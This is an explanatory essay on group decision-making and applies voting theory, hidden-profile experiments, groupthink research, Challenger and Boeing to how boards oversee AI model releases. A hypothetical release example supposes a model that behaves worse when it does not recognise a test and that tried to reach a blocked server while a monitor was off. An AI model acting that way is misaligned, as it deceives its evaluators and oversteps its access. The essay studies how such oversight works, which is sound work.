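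Dependence between decisions also matters. A group that makes a serious error in 2% of its decisions has a probability of 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, of making at least one over 20 independent decisions. To keep that probability below 1%, it would have to err in no more than about one decision in 2,000. If the same misunderstanding causes all the errors, then in the extreme case the group has a 2% chance of getting all 20 decisions wrong and a 98% chance of getting none wrong. Such dependence is better if one error would be catastrophic, but worse if the group could have survived a single error and learned from it.

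### When any one party can act alone

The top row of the table, where one approval is enough, describes what happens when several organisations can each take the same step without asking the others. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that in such cases the step will be taken too often, even if everyone involved wants only the common good.

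One example from Bostrom and colleagues is the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s, perhaps four governments knew it, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of the magazine the *Progressive* thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too early to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made a mistake when he released rabbits in Australia in 1859, which many other people could have done but had not.

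In their model, *N* agents consider an initiative whose true value, *V*, is negative. Each estimates the value with an independent random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Let *m* be the probability that one agent's error is large enough to make the initiative look good. Then the probability that at least one agent acts is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and *V* is −1, each agent has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The probability that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and about 58% with five. This can happen even if nobody is biased or selfish, because the most optimistic agent's estimate determines whether the initiative goes ahead.

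Auctions have a similar problem, the winner's curse. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

This limits what any one company's board can achieve. Suppose five companies are considering the same unsafe step, and each has a five-member board like the one above, which decides by majority and is right 83.7% of the time. If the boards err independently, the probability that at least one approves the step is 1 − 0.837⁵, or about 59%, so the step would probably happen even though each company's oversight is fairly good.

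Shared errors help a little here because they give the group fewer separate chances to make a mistake. If the five members in the original example can each act alone but rely on the same briefing half the time, the probability that an unsafe step proceeds falls from 0.83 to 0.57.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to do this is to share evidence, though people may still disagree afterward. Each person can also assume that everyone else is less enthusiastic and then ask whether the initiative still looks good. In one version of their model, the initiative's possible value and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. Each member of a group of two should then act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and in a group of four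 the threshold rises to 1.

Agents can also hand the decision to somebody else. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because there would be only one chance of error. In the five-member example, this would lower the probability that an unsafe step proceeds from 0.83 to 0.3, and a majority vote would lower it to 0.16. But a majority vote among the companies able to build a dangerous system would lean towards going ahead, because anyone who thought the technology too dangerous to develop would have no vote.

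The curse also works in reverse. If every party holds a veto, the most pessimistic party decides, and the group blocks too many good initiatives. In the table, this rule blocks 83% of safe steps. Bostrom and colleagues give the UN Security Council as an example, though they acknowledge that some of its vetoes reflect national interests. Governments that must all agree would face this problem even if they wanted the same thing.

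Bostrom and colleagues raise the objection to their own principle that many people whom later generations admire acted alone against prevailing opinion, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, cites the historical record as a reason to reject the principle. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by noting that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. An oversight arrangement can accommodate much of the objection by requiring agreement before a company releases a dangerous model while still letting any employee warn the public about one.

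Of the model's assumptions, AI companies are most likely to violate the one that everyone wants the common good. A company may gain a great deal from moving first while others bear much of the harm, so it has a reason to proceed even when it estimates that the total value is negative. The model also assumes that an initiative's value does not depend on who undertakes it. A developer with good safeguards may sincerely believe that the world is better off if it acts before a careless rival does. If several developers each believed this about themselves, they would all have another reason to hurry.

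### Members who vote against their own doubts

In the table, a rule that requires everyone's approval looks very safe, provided that members vote according to what they think. Feddersen and Pesendorfer showed in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998) that rational jurors might not do so when a jury must be unanimous to convict. A group that must be unanimous to proceed has the same structure.

If one member doubts the step's safety, her vote makes a difference only if the other four approve, since otherwise the step fails anyway. She should therefore vote as if the other four had approved. If they voted honestly, their four favourable judgements outweigh her one doubt. Assuming the step was equally likely to be safe or unsafe at the start, the odds that it is safe are now (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1. If she thinks the two errors are equally bad, she should approve.

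But if every member reasoned like this, they would approve everything and their approvals would mean nothing. The model instead predicts an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour that no member could improve on by changing alone. Here, members who think the step is safe approve it, and members who have doubts still approve it with probability about 0.58. An unsafe step then proceeds with probability 0.18, instead of 0.002, and the group still blocks a safe step with probability 0.49. A majority vote would do better on both counts, making each error with probability 0.16.

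Feddersen and Pesendorfer's result means that requiring more votes to convict may sometimes lead juries to convict more innocent people. Under unanimity, the probability of convicting an innocent person stays above some fixed level, however large the jury becomes. A natural reason to require more votes is that one error is much worse than the other. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* connects this idea to the English jurist William Blackstone's maxim that convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one.

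This problem may be less serious for small groups that face very large harms. A member suppresses her doubt only if she wants a looser rule than the one in force. In the five-member example, someone who considers a wrongful approval more than 12.7 times as bad as a wrongful block should vote honestly, because approvals from the other four would not be enough to reassure her. This threshold rises quickly with group size, reaching about 4,800 with twelve members, so even a very cautious member of a large body could have a reason to go along with the others.

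Members of an oversight body can usually talk to each other, unlike jurors in the basic model. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) replied that unanimity can be the best voting rule, and jurors can have good reason to vote honestly, if they can communicate or if a failure to agree leads to a mistrial. Both conditions have parallels in AI oversight, since a committee can discuss its doubts before voting and a developer can resubmit a blocked step. But discussion helps only if members want roughly the same thing, and a director who is close to management may have reasons not to mention a doubt.

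Few directors will calculate the odds as Feddersen and Pesendorfer's jurors do. But *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) found that many participants voted against their own information under unanimity, although the groups' decisions matched the theory less closely than the individual votes did. A director may also vote against her own information simply because she thinks that if four capable colleagues are satisfied, she has probably misunderstood something. She is more likely to mention her doubt if the chair asks for everyone's concerns before anyone knows how the others will vote.

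### Members who don't read the file

These calculations all assume that members have studied the evidence. Mukhopadhaya (2003), in *Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, pointed out that people in a larger group have less reason to do so. Everyone benefits from a correct decision, but preparing takes effort, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. As a result, a larger jury may reach worse decisions than a smaller one.

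Bag, Levine and Spencer (2005), in *A Note on: Jury Size and the Free Rider Problem*, restate Mukhopadhaya's model. The two possible states are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence. Each juror values a correct verdict at 1 and an incorrect one at 0, and can give up some utility to receive a private indication of the true state. The majority of informed jurors decides the verdict, and a coin toss breaks ties. A coin toss also decides when no juror is informed, whereas Mukhopadhaya gave the jurors a payoff of zero in that case.

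If each member who reads the file is right 70% of the time, the first reader raises the group's accuracy from 50% to 70%. A second reader adds nothing, because when two equally reliable readers disagree, the group decides by coin toss. A third raises accuracy by another 8.4 percentage points, a fourth adds nothing, and a fifth adds only 5.3 points.

Suppose each member values a correct decision at 1 and the effort of reading the file at −0.1. Someone deciding alone would read it, because the benefit is 0.2, and would be right 70% of the time. If five members share the decision and all follow the same strategy, each reads the file with a probability of about 0.18. Nobody reads it in about 36% of cases, and the group is right 63% of the time, less often than one person deciding alone.

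In Bag and colleagues' own example, where informed jurors are right 75% of the time and attention again costs 0.1, accuracy also fell steadily as the jury grew from one person to twelve. In another possible outcome, some jurors pay no attention and the rest know this and behave like a smaller jury, so adding jurors neither helps nor harms. A real board may work like this if everyone expects its one technical specialist to read the evaluations, but it then loses most of the protection that several judgements were supposed to give.

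Strict voting rules can weaken the incentive further. If all five members must approve a step and four of them vote honestly, the chance that those four all wrongly approve an unsafe step is 0.3⁴, or under 1%. The fifth member's careful reading therefore rarely changes the outcome for such a step. *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009) describes Nicola Persico's related result that a rule requiring a strong consensus to change the status quo is best only if members can get sufficiently accurate information, because otherwise they have too little reason to get any. This is a difficulty for AI oversight, where the risk of large harms favours strict rules but the evidence is often hard to interpret.

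Koriyama and Szentes are more optimistic about large committees. In their model, members choose whether to pay for information and then pool what they learn. The committee has a best size, but any larger committee still does better than one with two fewer members than the best size. So a company that does not know the right number of directors loses little by choosing too many.

Koriyama and Szentes's result requires the value of each extra piece of information to fall quickly in a particular way. The result does not hold for the five-member example, where every opinion is a yes or no of equal strength. Real reviewers can be mildly worried or nearly certain they have found a flaw, which is closer to the cases where the result holds. But Koriyama and Szentes also assume that members have no conflicts of interest and make the best decision with the information they have gathered. A board with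 a captured member might not meet either assumption.

Whether members read the file depends on their own stake in the result. If a director cared about an AI catastrophe as much as all its potential victims together, a week of reading would seem trivial by comparison. A part-time director with another job may feel only a small part of that loss and find the week much harder to spare. A developer could pay members to prepare and make each one responsible for a written opinion on a particular part of the evidence, so that nobody could leave all the reading to the others.

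## Laboratory experiments on groups

If each member of an oversight body studies a different part of the evidence, nobody can leave all the reading to the others, but the members then have to use discussion to combine what they have read. Since the 1980s, psychologists have tested how well groups do this, usually with a task called a hidden profile, in which each member's facts favour one option but all the facts together favour another.

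### A release decision as a hidden profile

Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model or delay it. All three know four reasons to release it: it passed the standard safety tests, it refuses nearly all harmful requests, outside testers found no serious flaw, and the previous model caused no serious incidents.

There are also seven reasons to delay. All three directors know one of them, that staff rushed the tests, and each director knows two more that the others don't. The first has heard from engineers that the model sometimes recognises tests and that it behaves worse when it doesn't recognise them. The second has heard from the security team that the model tried to reach a blocked server and that a monitor was off for a week. The third has heard from an outside researcher that there is a way around the model's refusals and that nobody has tested the proposed fix.

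If all these reasons have equal weight, each director sees four reasons to release and three to delay, so each comes to the meeting in favour of release. Together, though, they know seven reasons to delay. The numbers follow an example in Stasser and Titus (1985), *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*.

A full discussion would correct the mistake, but Stasser and Titus expected two biases to get in the way. More people can mention a fact if everyone knows it, and people tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer. Suppose each director independently mentions each reason for release with probability 0.5, and each reason for delay that she knows with probability 0.25. A reason for release then comes up unless all three directors leave it out, so its probability is

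1 − 0.5³ = 0.875.

A reason for delay that only one director knows has a 25% chance of coming up. On average, the directors mention 3.5 of the four reasons for release and about 2.1 of the seven reasons for delay. Each director learns only one new reason to delay and leaves with four reasons on each side. If the directors had mentioned both kinds of reason half the time, each would have learned two new reasons to delay, enough to change her mind.

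### What groups did with the facts

Stasser and Titus asked groups of four introductory psychology students at Miami University to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two had four of each. When every member read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. When each member read all of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, 18% of 38 groups chose him. Those groups still had all the facts between them, and the experimenters had warned them that members might have different information.

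Discussion tended to strengthen the mistake. Where the divided facts favoured candidate B, his support rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each happened to include at least two people who already preferred him.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups in which each member had only some of the facts were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Groups did better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew.

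Groups don't make better decisions just by talking longer about what everyone already knows. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. They spent more of the discussion on shared facts, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) filmed groups choosing a pilot for an airline. When the facts were divided among the members, the groups mentioned 79% of the shared information and 55% of the unshared.

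### Groups compared with individuals

Experimenters design hidden profiles to be hard for groups, so these results don't show that groups usually decide badly. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, had the same people work on the same kind of problem alone and in groups. Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, suspected that committees were slow to act.

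In the main experiment, Princeton students set the interest rate in a simulated economy and tried to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2%. A change in government spending disturbed the economy at an unannounced moment, and the students had to notice it among random fluctuations. There were 20 groups of five, and each student played 20 games alone and 20 with the group. The groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average, compared with 85.3 for individuals. Their first change to the interest rate went in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

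Blinder and Morgan also gave a simpler task to different students. The mix of red and blue balls in a virtual urn changed, and players had to guess which colour had become more common. Groups were right 89.3% of the time and individuals 84.3%. Practice may explain some of the difference, which shrinks to 2.9 percentage points when the first ten rounds of individual play and of group play are excluded.

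Groups didn't need significantly more evidence before they acted. In the simulated economy, they waited 2.3 quarters on average, while individuals waited 2.45. Blinder and Morgan didn't record how long the decisions took in real time, but they were "quite certain" that groups took longer. A committee might therefore be quick enough for a release decision that waits for the next set of test results, but too slow for an alarm that needs a response within half an hour.

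The gain in accuracy is smaller than the jury theorem would suggest. Individuals chose the right colour, or moved the interest rate in the right direction, about 84.3% of the time. If five people this accurate voted independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. The real groups were right 89% and 91% of the time on the two tasks. A likely reason is that all five members of a group saw the same data, so a misleading run of balls could mislead everyone.

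*Committees versus individuals* repeated the comparison with students at the London School of Economics, and the groups again did better. Majority voting explained some of the improvement, but being able to share information and see each other's votes added significantly more. In *Leadership in Groups*, Blinder and Morgan's follow-up, groups of eight did only very slightly better than groups of four, and groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one. On this evidence, a developer would gain little accuracy by adding directors who see the same information as existing ones.

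### Majority and unanimity in practice

Blinder and Morgan's groups scored almost the same whether they needed a majority (88.0) or everyone's agreement (88.6). The experimenters could hardly tell which rule a group was using, because once three or four members agreed, the rest usually joined them immediately. Requiring unanimity gives a board little protection if its doubters give way this easily.

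In *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey found that their experimental juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, even though many jurors voted against their own information. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts more such convictions under unanimity. The researchers could explain both results by allowing for random errors in people's votes, since one accidental vote to acquit can prevent a wrongful conviction under unanimity.

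*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used larger juries than earlier studies and also concluded that people vote strategically, but generally less than the theory predicts. A board that must be unanimous to proceed may therefore make fewer wrongful approvals than the theory suggests, at least if its members don't just follow the first few who agree.

### Group polarisation

A group that leans one way tends to lean further that way after discussion, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 1961, James Stoner asked management students for the lowest chance of success at which they would advise someone to take a risk, such as leaving a secure job for a new company. After discussion, groups tended to accept lower odds than their members had, on average, when answering alone. In later experiments, groups became more cautious on questions where people were cautious to begin with. Moscovici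 and Zavalloni (1969) found a similar effect in French students' political opinions. Discussion made the students more favourable to President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and more critical of Americans, whom they already viewed unfavourably.

Stasser and Titus describe one explanation, by Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur, of why discussion can make a group's views more extreme. Members hear arguments they hadn't thought of, and most of these support the side that most members already favour. People may also adjust their opinions to match what the group seems to admire.

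Becoming more certain is sometimes justified. Directors should be more confident that a model is safe after pooling their evidence if each brought separate evidence of its safety, but not if they all relied on the same briefing.

Polarisation makes the choice of directors more important. If management picks directors who are all slightly inclined to approve releases, discussion may make that inclination firm.

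### Groupthink and its tests

The best-known theory of bad group decisions began with historical cases. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), the psychologist Irving Janis examined American foreign policy failures, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, a failed attempt by US-backed Cuban exiles to overthrow Fidel Castro. He compared them with decisions he thought groups had made well, such as those made during the Cuban missile crisis.

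Janis argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about being right. He thought this was most likely when the group had little contact with outsiders, was under stress and had a leader who made his preference clear. Members then keep their doubts to themselves, put pressure on anyone who disagrees and treat silence as agreement. As a result, they consider too few alternatives, overlook the risks of the one they prefer and make no plan for its failure.

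The cases make the theory plausible but cannot prove it. Janis knew how each decision had turned out, and anyone who looks for conformity behind a fiasco will probably find some. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point to a similar weakness in later research that relied on people's ratings of past decisions. If the raters already believed that dissent helps groups, they may have seen more of it in the groups that succeeded.

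Controlled tests of Janis's groupthink theory have supported its claims about leaders better than its claims about close-knit groups. For *A Laboratory Test of Some Implications of Janis's Groupthink Hypothesis* (1977), Flowers trained some leaders to state their own view early and others to invite discussion. Groups with the more open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts, but whether the members were friends or strangers made no clear difference. In Leana's *A Partial Test of Janis' Groupthink Model* (1985), groups with directive leaders again discussed fewer alternatives. Contrary to the theory, members of close-knit groups held back less information than members of other groups.

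Familiarity among members can even help. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale asked groups to identify the suspect in a case. When everyone had all the clues, groups of strangers were the most likely to succeed. When individual members held critical clues, groups that included people who knew each other did better, because they pooled their information while strangers tended to combine their existing opinions.

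There is also some evidence that careless procedure leads to bad outcomes. *Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) describes a study of business students who ran a simulated company together. Teams that outside observers rated as more careful in setting goals, finding alternatives and weighing risks performed better. But the study did not assign teams to be careful, so more capable students might have both followed a better procedure and run the company better.

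Laboratory groups rarely have the shared history or face the stress that Janis described, so these results don't refute his full theory. The results do give a chair good reason to hear from everyone else before stating a preference, but they offer little support for breaking up a board on the grounds that its members get on well.

### Genuine and assigned dissent

Stasser and Titus expected groups to do better if their members disagreed at the start. They tried to cause disagreement by giving members different facts, but this didn't improve the groups' choices. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested the idea again by grouping people according to the candidates they actually preferred before the discussion.

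Each group of three acted as an airline's selection committee. One of the four candidates had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. In 116 of the 135 groups, the experimenters divided the information so that the best candidate looked worse than the rest.

| Members' information and first choices | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
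| Divided facts, all preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Divided facts, members disagreed but nobody preferred the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Divided facts, members disagreed and one preferred the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Disagreement seems to have helped even when everyone was wrong. The evidence for this is only moderately strong, because a difference as large as that between 7% and 26% would arise by chance about 4% of the time if disagreement had no effect. How it helped is clearer, since groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes instead of 15 and mentioned 71% of the facts instead of 54%. One group whose members all agreed chose by comparing preferences, without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

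One dissenter was as useful as three people with three different preferences. A dissenter who was right helped much more than one who was wrong. But the experimenters could not assign preferences at random, so part of that difference may be because members who saw the merits of the best candidate early were also better at judging the evidence.

A board whose members all agree could ask somebody to argue the other side. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the question freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues add that devil's advocacy may work partly because it structures the discussion, not because of the dissent itself.

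Charlan Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere dissent works better than a devil's advocate. She and her colleagues found that people who heard a minority view produced more and better solutions. In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), someone who held the minority view had more of this effect than someone playing devil's advocate. These experiments mostly measured individual thinking, so the results may not carry over to a group's final decision. Still, a developer that wants real argument on its safety committee would probably do better to appoint people who already disagree than to have members take turns playing devil's advocate.

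### Putting the facts on the table

A more direct remedy is to collect the facts before anyone argues for a decision. In *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, participants worked alone on hidden profiles, and those who listed and organised all the information were more likely to identify the best and worst options. The paper also reports earlier findings that people stick to a mistaken first preference even when they decide alone. So a director who hears a new fact may also need to see it beside the others and reconsider her choice.

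Procedures that only make people talk more do not always improve decisions. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared free discussion with a procedure in which members advocated particular options. The advocacy groups discussed more information, both shared and unshared, but decisions did not significantly improve as groups gained experience with the task.

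Before the meeting, each of the three directors in the release example could write down every relevant fact they know and its source. A secretary could combine the lists and mark the facts that only one director reported. The seven reasons for delay would then be on paper before anyone argued for a release. This works only if the directors recognise which facts are relevant, and they may overlook a warning sign that looks trivial on its own.

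### AI summaries and advice

A committee with thousands of pages of test results may ask an AI system to write the combined list instead. A good summary could solve the hidden profile by putting all eleven reasons on one page. But a summary that kept the most frequent points in the documents would tend to include what everyone already knew and omit what only one team had noticed, leaving all the directors with the same gap in their knowledge. If the model under review wrote the summary, the directors would also have to trust it to report evidence against itself.

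Working as a group may not make people more sceptical of AI advice. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked individuals and groups to predict whether defendants would reoffend, after giving them an AI's recommendation. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether or not its recommendation was right, but they were more confident when they overruled a wrong one.

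AI-written text can also help people agree. In *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation* (Tessler and colleagues, 2024), British participants discussed divisive political questions. They preferred an AI system's statements of their common ground to those written by human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards. This is useful when people need a compromise, but a safety committee may need somebody to keep arguing about an unexplained test result.

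Directors can protect themselves a little by writing down their own facts and doubts before they read an AI's summary, then checking the summary for anything it left out. If each director has also read some of the original documents, one of them might notice an omission.

### From student volunteers to directors

The 7% and 18% figures are not estimates of a real board's chance of finding the right answer. Participants in both hidden-profile experiments had to hand back their information sheets before the discussion and rely on memory, while directors can keep their papers, adjourn the meeting or ask for another test. Stasser and Titus also defined the "best" candidate as the one favoured by most of the available information, but in a real release decision, one fact about a model's behaviour might outweigh ten others.

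In other ways the students had an easier task than directors do. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that experimenters usually give groups more information than they would have outside the laboratory. In a hidden profile, the members together know every fact the group needs. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their participants that one candidate was clearly the best and that they would need all their information to find him. Directors don't know whether they are missing an important fact, and the person who knows it may be an engineer whom nobody has invited.

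The students also had no careers to protect and no reason to hide what they knew. A director who hopes for reappointment, or who approved the previous model, may keep quiet about a problem she remembers, and better lists and discussion rules do little to prevent this. Blinder and Morgan's players received clear scores over dozens of rounds, so they could learn from bad decisions. A board may make only a few large release decisions a year, and if a risky model causes no harm, its members may never find out whether they judged well or were lucky.

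Groups tend to neglect facts that only one member knows, and this finding is a better guide to real boards than any of the percentages from the experiments. It has appeared in dozens of experiments with different tasks, and even a senior director can't know what her colleagues haven't told her. A developer could test its own committee with a rehearsal in which staff prepare a realistic release file, divide the evidence of a serious flaw among several members' papers, and see whether the committee finds the flaw before it votes.

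## Oversight bodies in other hazardous fields

Engineers and directors who oversee rockets, reactors, aircraft and banks have their careers and often other people's lives at stake, unlike students in a laboratory experiment. Researchers have studied their decisions for decades, often with access to the kind of memos and minutes that AI companies keep private. These researchers disagree about whether good organisation can prevent rare disasters, and therefore about what an oversight body should spend its time on.

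### Theories of why organisations have accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back its emergency cooling. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are interactively complex and tightly coupled. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators may not be able to see. Tight coupling means that one failure leads quickly to the next, with little slack to stop it.

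If Perrow is right, a committee is no more likely than the designers to foresee the combination of failures that causes an accident. It may make things worse by asking for more safeguards, since each one is another part that can fail. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a metal plate, added as a safety measure, came loose and blocked the coolant. According to this theory, an oversight body does the most good by deciding whether a system should exist at all, or by requiring fewer connections between its parts and more time to catch errors. Perrow wanted to abandon nuclear power, but he thought society could live with chemical plants and airliners if their operators improved them.

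A group at Berkeley that included Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts was more hopeful. They studied air traffic control, a nuclear power plant and US Navy aircraft carriers as high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work constantly and very rarely have a serious accident. Roberts and the psychologist Karl Weick described how carrier crews keep track of each other's work and notice small errors early. In an emergency, the person who knows most about the problem tends to make the decision, whatever their rank. In a story often repeated in this literature, a seaman on the *Carl Vinson* reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the aircraft already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended the seaman at a ceremony.

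These researchers would expect a remote committee to be bad at deciding when to stop work. It could do more good by making sure people close to the work have the authority, time and staff to stop it themselves, and that nobody punishes them afterwards. A board could ask how often staff halted an AI training run last year and what happened to those who did.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the record of US nuclear weapons. He sided mostly with Perrow because he found so many close calls, although no weapon had ever gone off by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. One close call involved a bomber that the Air Force kept flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland as a safeguard, to check whether the base still existed if communications failed. In 1968, the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs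 on board. If it had hit the base, commanders might have thought that the Soviet Union had attacked.

The two theories are hard to test because an optimist can respond to an accident by saying that the organisation wasn't really a high-reliability one, and a pessimist can attribute a long safe period to luck. They also partly answer different questions. Perrow asked whether the risk can be zero, whereas the Berkeley group asked how some organisations keep it so low. Even a low risk at each release may be too high for a company deciding whether to release an AI system that could do irreversible harm.

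A third theory explains how a dangerous fault can come to seem normal. An organisation notices a departure from its own standard, finds a reason to accept it once, and then treats the absence of disaster as evidence that it was right, so the departure becomes the new standard. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance and developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

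### How NASA's reviewers accepted a known fault

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, had built the shuttle's solid rocket boosters in sections, with a pair of rubber O-rings to seal each joint. Hot gas escaped through one of these joints. NASA had known about problems with the joints for years:

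1. In 1977, a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly when it should have closed it. Some NASA engineers objected to the design, but managers accepted it because the second ring would act as a backup.
2. In 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded a ring on the second shuttle flight. They ran tests, found that a ring could seal even with deeper damage, and concluded that they had a safety margin.
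3. In 1982, NASA decided that it could no longer rely on the second ring as a backup. Its rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver the following year.
4. During 1984, damage became common. Reviewers began to treat erosion as expected, provided that it stayed within what they had seen or tested.
5. In 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found soot beyond a first ring. On a later flight, a first ring failed completely and the second one eroded. NASA formally barred further launches until somebody fixed the problem, then waived the bar for each flight.

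NASA had four levels of review before a launch, starting with the contractor and ending with the most senior officials. Reviewers at each level got a shorter summary than those at the level below, and by the time reports of O-ring erosion reached the top, experts had already accepted it as a familiar problem. This was the kind of hierarchy that Sah and Stiglitz studied, but it lacked the independent judgements that make one safe, because the upper levels mostly relied on the lowest.

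The evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather because the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. NASA managers challenged them on a conference call. Thiokol's managers then asked for a private discussion, in which one of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers voted to launch, and the engineers were not included in the vote. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard about the engineers' objection.

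The engineers had made a weak case with strong evidence. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, seven had damage to these joints, at temperatures from 53°F (12°C) to 75°F (24°C). Those seven flights alone show no clear pattern. But the 16 undamaged flights had all launched at 66°F or above. So all four flights below 66°F had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

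1 / (C(23,4) / C(7,4)) = 35 / 8,855 ≈ 0.4%,

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four flights out of *n*. Someone who picks the dividing line after seeing the data can make a pattern look stronger than it is, but this was a good enough reason to wait a day.

The space shuttle's 24 successful flights before the Challenger accident were much weaker evidence of its safety than they may have seemed. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, found that engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The probability of 24 safe flights in a row was about 79% (0.99²⁴) if the engineers were right and nearly 100% if the managers were. The safe flights were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, which is little reason to prefer it. An AI company that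 has released ten models without a disaster has even less evidence of this kind.

Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules, including the rules for granting waivers, though she had expected to find managers breaking them under pressure to keep to a schedule. Her account is more worrying for AI oversight than one of reckless managers or groupthink would be, because a committee that checks whether staff followed the procedure would have found that they did. A committee could do better by comparing each proposal with the original standard, rather than with whatever it accepted last time, and by keeping a list of every exception still in force. It could also keep the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. Thiokol's vice president of engineering later testified that he had felt he had to prove the launch was unsafe.

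Vaughan chose to study *Challenger* because it ended in disaster. NASA accepted many other faults that never destroyed a shuttle, so no one can infer from *Challenger* how often accepting a fault leads to an accident, or how many harmless flights a stricter committee would have stopped. The loss of *Columbia* in 2003 makes it less likely that *Challenger* was a fluke. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem before one fatally damaged *Columbia*'s wing.

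### Boeing's board before and after it had a safety committee

NASA's reviewers at least discussed the O-rings, but Boeing's board seems to have barely discussed aircraft safety before two of the company's 737 MAX jets crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor.

Under Delaware law, directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company, but only if they acted in bad faith, for example by making no effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks or by knowingly ignoring its warnings. In September 2021, Morgan Zurn, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, let shareholders pursue such a claim against Boeing's directors. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board didn't regularly discuss it, and no rule required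 management to report safety problems to the directors. The shareholders also alleged that after the first 737 MAX crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the plane was safe. Zurn did not find the directors liable, because at that stage she had to assume that the shareholders' specific allegations were true. But her ruling meant that directors of an aircraft maker risked liability if they left the monitoring of safety to management and regulators.

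The case ended in a settlement that paid the company $237.5 million and required reforms. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), a second ruling, describes the reforms. Boeing created an Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors, promised to have at least three directors with relevant expertise, and stopped letting one person be both chief executive and chair. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Management was supposed to tell the directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

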